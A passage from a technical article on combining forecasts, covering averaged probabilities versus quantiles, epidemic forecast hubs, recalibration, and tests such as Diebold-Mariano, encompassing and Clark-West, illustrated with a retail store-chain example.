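
1 + G / (4 × variance of the average forecast)

where G is again the mean squared gap between the forecasts. The slope is above 1 whenever the forecasts differ, so the outcomes vary more than the average forecast implies. In the example, G/4 and the variance are both 0.005, which gives a slope of 2. G/4 is also the amount by which averaging improves on the mean of the two Brier scores. For a given variance of the average forecast, the more two calibrated forecasts gain from averaging, the more overcautious their average becomes.

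However, group-specific forecasts from short records are seldom calibrated. In the chain with 20 weeks of data, a store that ran out in half of its recorded weeks was probably unlucky. If the true probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, such stores will run out in 40% of future weeks. The store's own forecast of 50% is therefore overconfident, and averaging it with the global 30% gives the right figure. Averaging always makes the more extreme forecast more cautious, which helps if that forecast was overconfident but hurts if it was calibrated.

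### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

A forecaster can also predict a whole distribution, giving a probability for every possible level of sales. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extend the theorem to this case. If two distributions are calibrated but different, averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that is too wide. They suggest that averaging often works well in practice because the individual distributions tend to be too narrow.

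There are two common ways to average distributions. *Probability averaging*, also called the linear pool, averages the two models' probabilities that sales will stay below each level. *Quantile averaging* averages the two models' sales levels for each probability. If one model gives a 90% chance of selling fewer than 60 units and the other a 90% chance of selling fewer than 70, the quantile average gives a 90% chance of selling fewer than 65.

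The table compares the methods for two normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a variance of 1.

| | First model | Second model | Probability average | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 95% interval | −1.96 to 1.96 | 0.04 to 3.96 | −1.65 to 3.65 | −0.96 to 2.96 |
| Chance of a value above 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 8.0% | 2.3% |

The probability average and the quantile average have the same mean, so the choice between them affects only the forecast's spread and shape, not its MSFE. The variance of the probability average is the mean of the two variances plus a quarter of the squared gap between the means, here 1 + 1. Quantile averaging leaves out the second term when both distributions are normal. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that the quantile average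 always has the lower variance.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles should depend on why the models disagree. Suppose a store has just changed managers, and head office doesn't know whether the store will keep its old sales pattern or become like the rest of the chain. One of the two forecasts will be about right, so the forecaster should average probabilities to keep both possibilities open. If the models differ only because each is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, averaging quantiles lets the errors partly cancel without widening the forecast to include a disagreement that isn't real uncertainty about the store.

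Howerton and colleagues tested this with four simulated models of an epidemic in a population of 1,000. When the models disagreed about whether immunity fades, total cases over a year could follow two quite different paths. The quantile average put much of its probability between those paths, where few outcomes fell, and the probability average scored better for 84% of simulated outcomes. Fading immunity hardly affected the size of the peak, so their peak forecasts differed mainly because the models assumed different transmission rates. When the true rate was the mean of the four assumed rates, the quantile average scored better for 71% of outcomes.

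The gap between a global and a group-specific model's forecasts usually reflects both real differences and noise. In the chain with ten weeks of sales records, H and V are both 4 and the equal-weight average has an MSFE of 42, so its distribution should have a variance of 42. Each method's result depends on whether the models' variances account for their errors.

| Variance of each model's distribution | Probability average (mean variance) | Quantile average | Correct variance |
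|---|---|---|---|
| 44 (weekly swings and the model's own error) | 46 | 44 | 42 |
| 40 (weekly swings only) | 42 | 40 | 42 |

If both models allow for their own errors, even the quantile average is slightly too wide, because the averaged forecast is more accurate than either model's. If both leave out their errors, the probability average has the right variance on average across the chain, but not at each store. A store whose recorded average is 50 would get a variance of 40, and one with a recorded average of 56 would get 49. With normal distributions, the correct variance is 42 for both, because the gap between the models does not predict the size of the averaged forecast's error when H equals V. A forecaster who can estimate the averaged forecast's MSFE should therefore use it as the variance at every store.

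Quantile averages of human judgments are often overconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which experts gave probability distributions. A test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the quantile average's probabilities were accurate in 28 of the studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

### The epidemic forecast hubs

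Forecast hubs collect predictions from many research teams and publish a combined forecast. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began doing this in April 2020, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a similar project for influenza called FluSight. Teams submit a set of quantiles for each state and week.

The hubs evaluate these forecasts with the *weighted interval score*, which averages a penalty over all the quantiles, so lower scores are better. For the median, the penalty is the absolute error. For the 90% quantile, the score penalizes each hospital admission above the forecast nine times as heavily as each admission below it.

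The COVID-19 hub first used the mean of the teams' quantiles but switched to the median in July 2020. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, explain that software errors and faulty data sometimes produced extremely inaccurate forecasts, which can badly distort the mean but have little effect on the median. The median offers no such protection when combining only a global and a group-specific forecast, because the median of two numbers is their mean.

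*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) compares equal-weight combinations of 42 influenza models over the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. The baseline in the table projects the latest count forward. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the forecast interval.

| Forecast | Score relative to baseline | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
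|---|---|---|---|
| Probability average | 0.73 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 0.80 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 0.84 | 46% | 78% |
| Best single model | 0.68 | 40% | 85% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 50% | 78% |

The probability average did best of the three combinations, as we would expect when the individual models are overconfident. The 95% intervals of the ten models that forecast regularly enough to be listed contained between 45% and 92% of outcomes. The 2022–23 season also had an unusually early and large peak, which favored wide intervals. Shandross and colleagues found that the quantile methods did better in calmer periods. Three single models beat every combination, but forecasters could not have identified them in advance.

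Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, asked whether FluSight should replace its equal-weight median with a weighted mean or weighted median. They based the weights on accuracy over the previous two, four or six weeks, which gave six versions. The table gives scores relative to the equal-weight median, so values below 1 are improvements.

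| Forecasts | Season | Best of six | Worst of six | Weighted median, two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2022–23 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| States | 2023–24 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| States | 2024–25 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| National | 2022–23 | 0.97 | 3.59 | 1.10 |
| National | 2023–24 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| National | 2024–25 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.91 |

One of the weighted versions did best every time, but choosing the best of six afterwards exaggerates the benefit of weighting. Frutos and colleagues conclude that no version was consistently better and that the equal-weight median may remain preferable for now. That is fair for the state and national results together, but a little pessimistic about the states, where both two-week versions beat equal weights in all three seasons. Weighting probably worked better for the states because there was more data. The state weights came from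 the forecasts for all states and territories, while the national weights came from a few weeks of a single series.

Results from Europe are closer to a tie. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) used a year of COVID-19 forecasts for five countries. Combining only the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best recent scores was not clearly better than taking the equal-weight median of all the models. Adding models usually helped most when going from two to four, so averaging only two forecasts may miss much of the benefit that the hubs get from combining.

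None of these studies pairs a global model with a group-specific one. They provide evidence on how well equal weights work for distributions in general, and on how often the individual distributions are too narrow.

### Recalibrating the average

A forecaster can correct an overcautious average by adjusting it to match past outcomes. Ranjan and Gneiting propose the *beta-transformed linear pool*, which passes the averaged probability through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its two parameters control how far probabilities move towards the extremes, and setting both to 1 leaves them unchanged. According to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), forecasters use this method less often than plain averaging and have to estimate its parameters from training data.

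Fitting these parameters adds estimation error, just as fitting weights does. In the example with busy weeks and high-risk stores, doubling the average's distance from 30% lowers the Brier score by 0.005. Estimating that slope from n past forecasts raises the score by about 0.19/n, so a single store would need more than 38 weeks of data to benefit. If all 200 stores share one slope, 20 weeks provide 4,000 forecasts and the increase is negligible.

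The order of combining and recalibrating also matters. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, a weighted combination of 27 influenza forecasters scored better when it was recalibrated after combining than when each forecaster was recalibrated first. This is because, by the theorem, averaging calibrated forecasts makes them uncalibrated again. The researchers fitted each season's correction to all the other seasons, including later ones, which a forecaster could not do in real time.

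A correction can also go out of date. The 95% intervals of FluSight's equal-weight median for state-level forecasts contained only 81% of outcomes in 2022–23, but 92% and 91% in the next two seasons. If errors were roughly normal, the CDC would have had to widen the intervals by about half to reach 95% coverage in the first season. The same widening would have raised coverage to about 99% in the next two seasons, making the intervals too wide.

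## How can one test whether a structured model adds value beyond the average?

Beating the global model is weak evidence that a structured model's extra detail is useful, because the equal-weight average may beat the global model too. In the chain with ten weeks of records, the global and store models both have an MSFE of 44. A structured model with an MSFE of 42.5 would improve on both by 3.4% but would still be less accurate than their equal-weight average, which has an MSFE of 42.

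### Five forecasts to compare

A fair comparison tests the structured model and the simple alternatives on the same held-out data. The table uses the earlier example of the old store with 160 weeks of records and the new store with two. The structured model weights each store's own forecast according to the length of that store's record.

| Forecast | MSFE | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
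| Global | 44.00 | The starting point |
| Store's own | 50.13 | Whether H is larger than V |
| Equal-weight average | 43.53 | The gain from averaging, with nothing to estimate |
| One fitted weight | 42.87 | The gain from adjusting the weight to H and V |
| Structured model | 41.78 | The gain from treating the stores differently |

The structured model's MSFE is 2.22 lower than the global model's. Plain averaging would have lowered the global model's MSFE by 0.47, and fitting a single weight for both stores would have lowered it by another 0.66. Only the remaining 1.09, just under half of the total reduction, comes from treating the two stores differently.

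All five forecasts need the same inputs and the same cutoff dates. If only the structured model uses prices, its advantage may come from the prices rather than its structure. The forecaster also has to decide in advance what to do when a store's record is too short to fit its own model. It is reasonable to use the global forecast for those stores, but they should stay in the test because a structured model may help them most.

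### Is the structured model more accurate?

If the structured model has the lower MSFE on the held-out data, the difference could still be luck. The usual test dates from a 1995 article by Diebold and Mariano. Let a be the equal-weight average's error in some period and s the structured model's error. The loss difference is

d = a² − s²

and it is positive when the structured model does better. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, give the test statistic as

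DM = √T × (mean of d) / ω

where T is the number of held-out periods and ω² is the long-run variance of d, which includes its correlation with its own past values. For forecasts one period ahead, the standard version assumes no such correlation, so ω is just the standard deviation of d. In a large sample, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In a small one, a common correction replaces √T with √(T − 1) and takes the critical value from Student's t distribution.

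The airline forecasts from 1953 show that the size of a gain isn't enough to establish its significance. The average had an MSFE 46 lower than exponential smoothing and 38 lower than Box-Jenkins. Yet the corrected statistic is only 0.92 for the larger gain, compared with 2.14 for the smaller one. July alone accounts for 95% of the advantage over smoothing, while the advantage over Box-Jenkins is spread over many months. With twelve months, the critical value is 2.20, so neither gain is significant.

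Forecasts for several periods ahead need more care because their errors overlap. A shock in week 10 affects every six-week forecast made in weeks 4 to 9. The usual estimate of ω² allows for this overlap, but in short records it can be negative, which makes the statistic impossible to compute. In the 2017 simulations, this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts made six periods ahead, and more than 40% of the time with eight. A version by Coroneo and Iacone, whose variance estimate is always positive, performed best overall. *ForeComp* (2026) describes an R package with several such versions.

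### Does it add information?

A structured model can be less accurate than the average and still be worth using, because the two can be combined. Suppose the average has an MSFE of 1.00, the structured model has an MSFE of 1.02, and the average product of their errors is 0.95. The formula for the optimal weight then gives the structured model

w = (1.00 − 0.95) / (1.00 + 1.02 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.12 ≈ 0.42

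and the combination has an MSFE of about 0.98. A forecaster who looked only at the ranking would discard the structured model and lose a 2% improvement. Nor does the forecaster have to estimate the weight of 0.42 to get it. Giving the average and the structured model one half each also yields 0.98.

One forecast *encompasses* another if the other deserves no weight in the best combination. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, note that a regression is the natural way to test this, but find that the regression test is unreliable when errors are not normally distributed. Their alternative uses the Diebold-Mariano statistic with a different d:

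d = a(a − s)

The mean of this d is the numerator of the weight, 0.05 in the example. If the mean is significantly above zero, the structured model adds information. The test is one-sided because it assumes the weight can't be negative.

The two versions of d are closely related:

a² − s² = 2a(a − s) − (a − s)²

In the example, the means are −0.02 = 0.10 − 0.12. The structured model is more accurate than the average only if its new information outweighs the squared gap between the two forecasts, but any new information is enough to make it useful in a combination. So a structured model that is truly more accurate than the average always adds information, but one that adds information may still be less accurate.

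Swapping a and s tests whether the average adds anything to the structured model. It does here, since the average has a weight of 0.58. If the structured model encompassed the average, head office could drop the average.

The structured model may get a positive weight only because it corrects a bias in the average, without adding information about the groups. The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* describes a regression by Fair and Shiller that helps distinguish these cases. It regresses the outcome on both forecasts, with an intercept to absorb any constant bias and coefficients that need not sum to one.

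The structured model may also beat the equal-weight average only because it uses a better weight than one half. With three weeks of records per store, the equal-weight average has an MSFE of 44.3. A hierarchical model of the store averages would give each store's own record a weight of about 0.23 and reach roughly 43.1. Given enough data, it would pass the encompassing test against the equal-weight average. It would add nothing to the combination with one fitted weight, because the two forecasts would be practically the same. Head office should therefore run both the accuracy test and the encompassing test against equal weights and again against the fitted weight.

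### Larger models and estimation error

The global model is a special case of many structured models, the one in which all group differences are zero. Statisticians call such a pair *nested*. If the groups really are identical, the structured model estimates differences that don't exist, and this noise raises its MSFE. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, therefore subtract the mean squared gap between the two forecasts (G) from the larger model's MSFE before comparing:

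adjusted difference = MSFE of smaller model − (MSFE of larger model − G)

The test rejects equality at the 5% level if the t-statistic is above 1.645. In 48 sets of simulations with identical true models, a test at the 10% level without the adjustment typically rejected less than 1% of the time, so it would have missed many real differences. With the adjustment, it typically rejected about 8% of the time.

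By the identity above, the adjusted difference is twice the mean of the encompassing d, so it measures whether the larger model contains useful information, not whether its forecasts are more accurate. For the chain with three weeks of records, the global model has an MSFE of 44 and the store models have 53.3. The mean squared gap between their forecasts is H + V, or 17.3, so the adjusted difference is 44 − (53.3 − 17.3) = 8. This equals 2H, as it would for any length of record. With enough held-out data, the Clark-West test would correctly conclude that the stores differ, but with only three weeks of records, switching to the store models would increase the MSFE by 9.3.

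Giacomini and White start from the manager's problem in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2006). They compare forecasting methods, where a method includes the model, the estimation procedure and the amount of data. The error from fitting a store model to three weeks of data therefore counts against it, as it should. Their framework covers nested models and Bayesian estimation. It assumes the forecaster fits each model to a limited window of recent data, so estimation error does not vanish as the data accumulate.

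Giacomini and White also test whether information available today predicts which method will do better. Head office could regress the loss difference on how far next week's price is from its average, since both H and V depend on that distance. A clear relationship would be a reason to use the structured model only in some weeks.

However, Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, prove that the hypothesis Giacomini and White test can't be true under a rolling window. That hypothesis is that two methods are equally accurate given everything known at the time. Simple algebra suggests why it fails. Two forecasts have the same expected squared error in a given week only if they are identical or the best possible forecast lies exactly halfway between them. For the methods to be equally accurate every week, their equal-weight average would have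 to be the best possible forecast whenever the two differ. Zhu and Timmermann also find that Giacomini and White's approach can give badly wrong rejection rates when it is used only to test whether two methods are equally accurate on average.

The Diebold-Mariano statistic, computed on the forecasts as made, is the natural starting point for choosing between the structured model and the average. The Clark-West adjustment is useful for testing whether the differences in the structured model are real, which is a separate question.

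### Errors shared across groups

With 200 stores and 50 held-out weeks, head office has 10,000 loss differences. These are not independent, because a heat wave or a holiday affects many stores in the same week. Suppose the loss differences of any two stores in the same week have a correlation of 0.1, and different weeks are independent. The 10,000 values then carry about as much information as 480 independent ones. If the methods were equally accurate, a test that ignored the correlation would give a significant result about 67% of the time instead of 5%.

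*Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) found errors of this size in simulations. In one design, the groups fell into five clusters, each with its own shared shocks. A test that assumed independent groups usually rejected a true hypothesis more than 40% of the time with 50 groups and more than 70% with 100, and even 1,000 periods of data did not help.

The remedy is to average the loss differences over all groups in each period, then apply the Diebold-Mariano formula to those averages:

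panel DM = √T × (mean of the period averages) / (their long-run standard deviation)

Although the number of groups no longer appears, averaging over more groups makes the period averages less variable if the groups are not too closely related. The method allows any pattern of correlation between groups within a period. It also works for the encompassing test, with a(a − s) in place of a² − s².

This version needs a fairly long test period. In one of the simulations by Qu and colleagues, where forecast errors were highly persistent, a closely related test rejected a true hypothesis about 25% of the time with 50 periods. They also propose dividing the held-out period into a few blocks, such as five or ten, and applying an ordinary t-test to the block averages. This kept the false rejection rate near 5% in all their simulations. With 50 weeks, head office could use five blocks of ten weeks each.

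### Choosing models and weights

A developer may try many versions of a structured model and report the best. If ten versions are all exactly as accurate as the average and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes a one-sided test at the 5% level. The best of the ten looks, on average, about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. In practice the versions are similar, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

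*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes a procedure for comparing many methods at once. It first tests whether all the candidates are equally accurate. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the worst candidate and tests the rest again, stopping when it can no longer reject equality. The remaining set contains the best method with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. If the data are uninformative, most candidates remain. When both the average and a structured model remain, the data give no firm reason to prefer the more complicated one. The starting set must include every version the developer tried, because the procedure can't correct for versions already discarded.

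Choosing weights on the test data causes a similar problem. The best weights for the airline forecasts in the first half of 1953 had an MSFE of 158 over those six months, 23% below the 206 of equal weights, but they did far worse than equal weights in the second half. Likewise, if the weight of 0.42 in the encompassing example comes from the test data, only later data can confirm the gain.

Head office can avoid both problems by dividing its records into three consecutive periods. It fits the models on the earliest, chooses the weights and the version of the structured model on the next, and uses the latest for one final comparison.

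### How many comparisons a test needs

Useful gains over the average are often only 1% or 2%, and tests can easily miss them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a forecaster needs about

(2.8 × standard deviation of d / true difference)²

independent comparisons. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80%. Suppose the MSFEs are about 1, the true difference is 0.02 and the loss differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecaster then needs (2.8 × 25)², or 4,900.

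| Independent comparisons | Standard error | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 24% |
| 4,900 | 0.007 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 98% |

With 100 comparisons, the observed difference has to be about 0.1 to be significant, which is five times the true difference. A test this small therefore usually gives no significant result, and any significant gain it does show is greatly exaggerated.

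Having many groups makes an improvement easier to detect if their loss differences are not too strongly correlated. In the chain with 40 weeks of records, the best weight lowers the MSFE from 41.25 to 40.8. With normal errors, detecting this difference would take about 2,900 independent comparisons. Collecting them would take 55 years from a single store but only 15 weeks from 200 independent stores. If the stores were correlated, it would take considerably longer than 15 weeks.

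Showing that a structured model adds information can also take far fewer comparisons than showing which forecast is more accurate. In the example with MSFEs of 1.00 and 1.02, and with normal errors, the ordinary loss difference has a standard deviation of 0.69, so detecting the difference of 0.02 would take about 9,200 comparisons. The encompassing d has a larger mean, 0.05, and a smaller standard deviation, 0.35, so the one-sided test needs only about 300. A forecaster with 1,000 comparisons could be fairly sure that the structured model belongs in the combination without knowing whether it is more or less accurate than the average.

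An insignificant result does not show that two methods are equally good. For example, *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares combinations of neural networks with the naive forecast that tomorrow's value of the S&P 500 stock index will equal today's. The naive forecast had slightly smaller errors, but the differences were not significant (test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15). The paper rightly concludes that the test set was too small to reveal a meaningful difference, not that the networks matched the naive forecast.

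With 1,000 comparisons and an observed gain of 0.02, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.05, so the structured model could be anywhere from 1% worse than the average to 5% better. If head office decided beforehand that it would need a gain of 3% to justify the cost of running the structured model, this result doesn't settle whether to use it, because the interval includes gains both above and below 3%.

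### A check with random groups

Even when averaging helps, the group labels may not be the reason. Two models fitted to different data make partly different mistakes, so averaging can reduce the error whether or not the groups differ. To check, head office can shuffle the group labels among the training records, keeping the group sizes the same, then refit the group models and repeat the comparison on the held-out data.

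In the chain, this means randomly dividing the 2,000 store-weeks into 200 groups of ten. A random group's average contains almost no information about the store it now represents. Its estimation error is also slightly larger, 4.4 instead of 4, because the group mixes weeks from different stores.

| Forecast | MSFE, real stores | MSFE, random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Group-specific | 44.0 | 48.4 |
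| Equal-weight average | 42.0 | 45.1 |

Averaging lowers the global model's MSFE by 2 with the real stores but raises it by 1.1 with random groups, so the gain in the chain comes from real differences between stores. The gap in MSFE between the two averages, 3.1, is a little over three quarters of H and doesn't depend on the noise in weekly sales, so it provides a second estimate of H from held-out data.

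The result can be different with neural networks or decision trees, whose forecasts vary from one training run to the next. Suppose all stores are identical, and this instability adds 2 to the MSFE of a global network and 3 to that of networks trained on random groups. If the errors are unrelated, the equal-weight average adds only (2 + 3)/4, or 1.25. Averaging helps even though there is no heterogeneity, because it makes the forecasts steadier. Head office would do better to train the global network twice and average the two versions, which needs no labels and adds only 1.0 if their errors are also unrelated. For unstable methods, the comparison should therefore include an average of two global models alongside the other five forecasts.

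How to shuffle the labels depends on the model. Each training record has to keep its own inputs, such as the price and the previous week's sales, or the shuffle will destroy relationships that have nothing to do with the labels. If the groups are regions with many stores each, head office can move whole stores between regions. A random region may still produce a small gain because it contains the store's own records, so the gain from real regions should be compared with the gain from random ones. One shuffle can be unusual by chance, so it helps to run many. If the labels carried no information, the real labels would give a larger gain than each of 99 random shuffles only about once in 100 times.

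### Results by group

An overall test can hide large regional differences that cancel out. If the structured model is clearly better than the average in two regions and clearly worse in two others, the mean loss difference could be zero, and head office would miss the chance to use the better method in each region.

Qu and colleagues found differences of this kind when they compared forecasts from the International Monetary Fund with private-sector forecasts collected by Consensus Economics for 1990 to 2019. For GDP growth, they mostly could not reject equal accuracy, except in 2008, at the peak of the financial crisis, when the Fund's forecasts became relatively more accurate. The Fund's forecasts of current-year inflation were significantly better overall, mostly because of their accuracy for countries outside the advanced economies.

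Their test for clusters of groups takes the mean loss difference in each cluster and applies a t-test to those means. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2024), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data*, object that this can miss differences with opposite signs. If four independent regions have statistics of 3, 3, −3 and −3, their mean is zero and the t-test detects no difference. Akgun and colleagues instead use a joint test, which in this simple case adds up the squared statistics. The total is 36, far above the critical value of 9.5.

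The objection is correct, but the joint test can reject a true hypothesis too often. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, the version that allows for correlation between groups did so 25% to 57% of the time with 50 periods, even when the groups were independent and errors only moderately persistent. Akgun and colleagues report much better performance in their simulations. With a short test period and only a few regions, a simpler approach is to run the panel Diebold-Mariano test separately in each region at a stricter significance level. For four regions, testing each at the 1.25% level keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, provided the individual tests are reliable.

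Testing every store separately is less useful because, with 200 stores and no real differences, about ten would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. Forming regions after seeing where the structured model did well can also produce significant results by chance. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) develops tests for cases where the researcher has to find the clusters in the data. Head office can also group the stores by their results in earlier weeks and test those groups on later weeks.
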